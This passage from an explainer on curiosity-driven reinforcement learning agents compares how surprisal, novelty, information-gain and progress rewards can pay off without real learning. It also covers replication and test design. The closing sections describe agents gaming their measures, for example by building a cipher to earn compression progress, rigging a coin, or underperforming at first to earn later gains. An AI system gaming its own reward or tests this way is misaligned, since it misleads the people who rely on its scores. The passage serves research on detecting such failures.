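Researchers more often add noise to an ordinary environment and measure how much less the agent explores. This shows how easily noise distracts the agent, but an agent that ignores noise isn't necessarily learning. Hou and colleagues found that their learning-progress agent's reward in Montezuma's Revenge fell gradually, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new part of the game. A reward for learning should follow this pattern, but a novelty bonus would follow it too.

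The test also misses the encryption device that an agent could build to earn compression progress. If a tester replaced the encrypted stream with real noise, no key would help compress it, and the reward would disappear. The agent would pass the test even though it had created the pattern itself. Conversely, an agent may fail because a real pattern is still too difficult for it and surprises it as much as noise does.

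### Subtracting losses from gains

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for moving towards a goal while learning to ride a bicycle. The agent could collect unlimited reward by riding in small circles, with no net progress towards the goal.

A tester can score the agent's predictions at regular intervals and add up all the changes, including the negative ones. This exposes an agent that repeatedly forgets and relearns the same thing. The test should cover a long period, because a correct update can temporarily make predictions worse. The scores also have to measure accuracy rather than confidence, because an agent can become more confident in something false.

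Subtraction can work better as a test than as a reward. Potential-based rewards add up to the same total over an episode whatever the agent does, so an agent with no other reward would have no reason to explore.

### Replicating a finding

When a system reports discoveries about the world, other researchers can check them with new data. In the earlier example of 500 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, the first round of tests produced 40 true findings and about 22 false ones. If a second team tests these findings with the same error rates, it will confirm about 32 of the true findings and one of the false ones. The share of false findings falls from 36% to about 3%, but about eight true findings are lost. If only 10 of the 500 hypotheses are true, the share falls from about 75% to 16%, so a single replication is less convincing when true effects are rare.

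These figures assume that the two teams' errors are independent. If both teams use the same faulty instrument, the mistake will probably replicate too. Replication also can't show that a finding is new, because a result that earlier findings already implied will probably replicate.

### Six rewards in 100 states

In a simulation, a tester can compare an agent's model directly with the true environment. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) did this for six intrinsic rewards in *Merits of Curiosity*. Three were novelty, surprisal and information gain. A fourth, *empowerment*, rewards an agent for reaching states where its actions have many distinct and predictable outcomes. The *maximum occupancy principle* combines surprisal with a reward for varying one's actions. *Successor-predecessor exploration* favours states that are easy to reach from the agent's current state but hard to reach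 from elsewhere.

The researchers compared five classes of environment. Each environment had 100 states, with four rooms of 16 states and corridors between them. Neutral environments had only ordinary rooms. A second class had a *sink*, a room with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it, and a third had a *source*, a room with 50 leading out. A fourth had a stochastic room, where an action sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring state. Mixed environments had one room of each kind.

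The agents began with no knowledge and estimated where each action led by counting. If an agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $C_{s,a}$ times and ended up in $s'$ on $C_{s,a,s'}$ of them, its estimate is

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{C_{s,a,s'}+\frac{1}{100}}{C_{s,a}+1}.$$

An agent estimates a 1% probability that an untried action will lead to any given state, so the first outcome has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. If the action always leads to the same state, the surprisal falls to 0.99 bits the second time and 0.15 bits the tenth. If it instead leads to one of four neighbouring states at random, the average surprisal settles at 2 bits.

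After 2,000 steps, the researchers measured the share of states the agent had never visited, the error in its estimated probabilities, and how unevenly it had spread its visits. Spreading visits evenly matters in a changing world, because an agent that never returns to a place will miss whatever appears there later. The researchers then repeated the comparison in 135 variants of the environments. Information gain generally did best at discovering states and building an accurate model, and novelty did best at spreading visits evenly.

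No reward won everywhere, because each one makes agents do something that helps in some environments and hurts in others:

- **Trying every action.** Agents that seek surprisal or information gain do this, and it improves their model. In an environment with a sink, however, many actions lead to the same room, so novelty-seekers discovered states faster.
- **Avoiding familiar states.** Novelty-seekers do this, which helps them escape a sink. But to learn where all the exits of a source room lead, an agent has to return there many times.
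- **Heading for rare states.** This worked very well when the states formed a straight line. When the paths branched like a tree, novelty-seekers missed parallel branches and were among the worst at discovery and model accuracy.

Gruaz and colleagues therefore suggest repeating an earlier experiment, which found that novelty drove people's exploration, in an environment with more branches. The original environment was close to a straight line.

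Surprisal-seekers did well on discovery and model accuracy, even though they later spent much of their time in the stochastic room. Their surprise led to learning at first and stopped doing so only once they had learned enough. The researchers confirmed this by giving agents the true probabilities, which left them nothing to learn. The surprisal-seekers still favoured the stochastic room, while the information-seekers received no reward and moved at random.

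The reward records barely showed this difference. When Gruaz and colleagues computed all the rewards for an agent that moved at random while still learning, surprisal and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87.

A reward that combined novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures. It also did well when the researchers hid a reward in the environment. But the study doesn't cover several ways an agent can be surprised without learning, because its agents had perfect memory, could represent the true environment and couldn't build anything. The researchers also tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each combination of reward, measure and environment, which a designer facing an unknown environment couldn't do.

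### An agent that switches between seeking and avoiding surprise

*SMiRL* (2019) describes agents that earn reward for avoiding surprise, so they try to keep their observations predictable. This can produce useful behaviour in an unstable environment. In Tetris, for instance, clearing rows keeps the screen in familiar states. But such an agent may stand still in a quiet maze.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that chooses between the two goals. During an episode it estimates how often each kind of object appears in each position, and it earns either the surprisal of each new state or minus the surprisal. A separate algorithm picks the goal at the start of each episode. As feedback, it uses the relative difference between the entropy of the agent's states, $H$, and that of an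 agent acting at random:

$$f=\left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}}-H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

The idea is that a random agent can't control its surroundings, so entropy much higher or lower than the random agent's shows control. The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris, and did well in both without any reward for the task. In a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, it did about as well as an agent trained on game points, but in simplified Seaquest and Space Invaders, controlling entropy had little to do with playing well.

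The feedback rewards a change in entropy, whether or not the agent has learned anything useful. In another experiment, the agent moved around a field of randomly flying butterflies, and catching them made the field more predictable. When there were few butterflies, a random agent caught hardly any, so catching them produced the larger difference, and the switching agent caught almost all of them. When there were many, even a random agent caught a lot, so the switching agent learned to avoid butterflies because that made its results differ more from the random agent's.

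A noisy television with a remote control would probably be worse. In most of the experiments the entropy can't fall below zero, so an agent can get feedback of at most $f=1$ by avoiding surprise, but there is no such limit for seeking it. If a random agent's states have an entropy of 100 bits and constantly changing channels raises this to 250, the feedback is 1.5, more than the agent could get by avoiding surprise. Hugessen and colleagues did not test this case.

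### Which measures fail in which ways?

The table shows the evidence that each measure rewards empty surprise. "Demonstrated" means that an experiment or simulation showed the failure, and "argued" means that only an argument or calculation supports the claim.

| Measure | Noise | Resets | Self-made puzzles | Biased updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal or prediction error | Demonstrated: a television delayed agents in a maze | Demonstrated: forgetting raised the error on an unchanging screen | Argued: an encrypted stream is as surprising as noise | Argued: a false belief about a fair coin raises surprisal from 1 to 1.126 bits |
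| Novelty bonus | Demonstrated: agents spent extra time in a noisy room | Demonstrated: fading visit counts ruined exploration | Argued: every new pattern counts as a new state | Unknown |
| Bayesian surprise or information gain | Demonstrated for approximations, but theorists have ruled it out for ideal agents | Demonstrated: AutoDiscovery counted implied findings as new surprises | Argued: an agent with limited computation can be surprised by its own cipher | Demonstrated: with a wrong model, seeking information made predictions worse |
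| Learning progress | Unknown: noise reduced coverage by 12%, which may be chance | Argued: relearning forgotten material pays again | Argued: an agent can memorise one random picture after another | Argued: predictions of a faulty record can improve |
| Compression progress | Unknown in trained agents, but in theory noise earns nothing | Unknown | Argued: the encryption device | Argued: a record with missing tails takes fewer bits to store |

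Random network distillation provides evidence for the first two rows, because its reward is a prediction error that works like a novelty bonus.

### When the test becomes the reward

Any of these tests can stop working if the agent earns reward for its score. An agent rewarded for predicting coin flips could make its predictions perfect by swapping the fair coin for one with two heads. The predictions would be true, but only because the agent had made the world simpler. An agent rewarded for improving could deliberately do badly at first, unless the reward also subtracts losses. The repetition test is no safer as a target, because a reward that fades with time would pass it.

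Lidayan and colleagues warn that stronger algorithms may be better at finding behaviour that raises the added reward but does worse on the real goal. Potential-based rewards prevent this in theory, but according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the guarantee applies to an agent that has already found an optimal policy. An agent that is still learning may get stuck before it finds such a policy.

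Testers can make a test harder to game by keeping its details secret. Warrier and colleagues tell agents which kind of task to expect but not which rule will change or which arrangement to produce, and they keep some of their problems private. New test data also help, because an agent can't adapt to data that don't exist yet.

Researchers can spoil a test by using it to choose among agents, even if the agents never see their scores. Suppose they train 100 agents with different curiosity rewards, have each one guess the same 100 fair flips, and keep the agent with the best score. If all 100 agents guess at random, the best will typically get about 62 right. Its curiosity will seem to have helped it learn something about the coin, and researchers will only find out that it was lucky by testing it on new flips.
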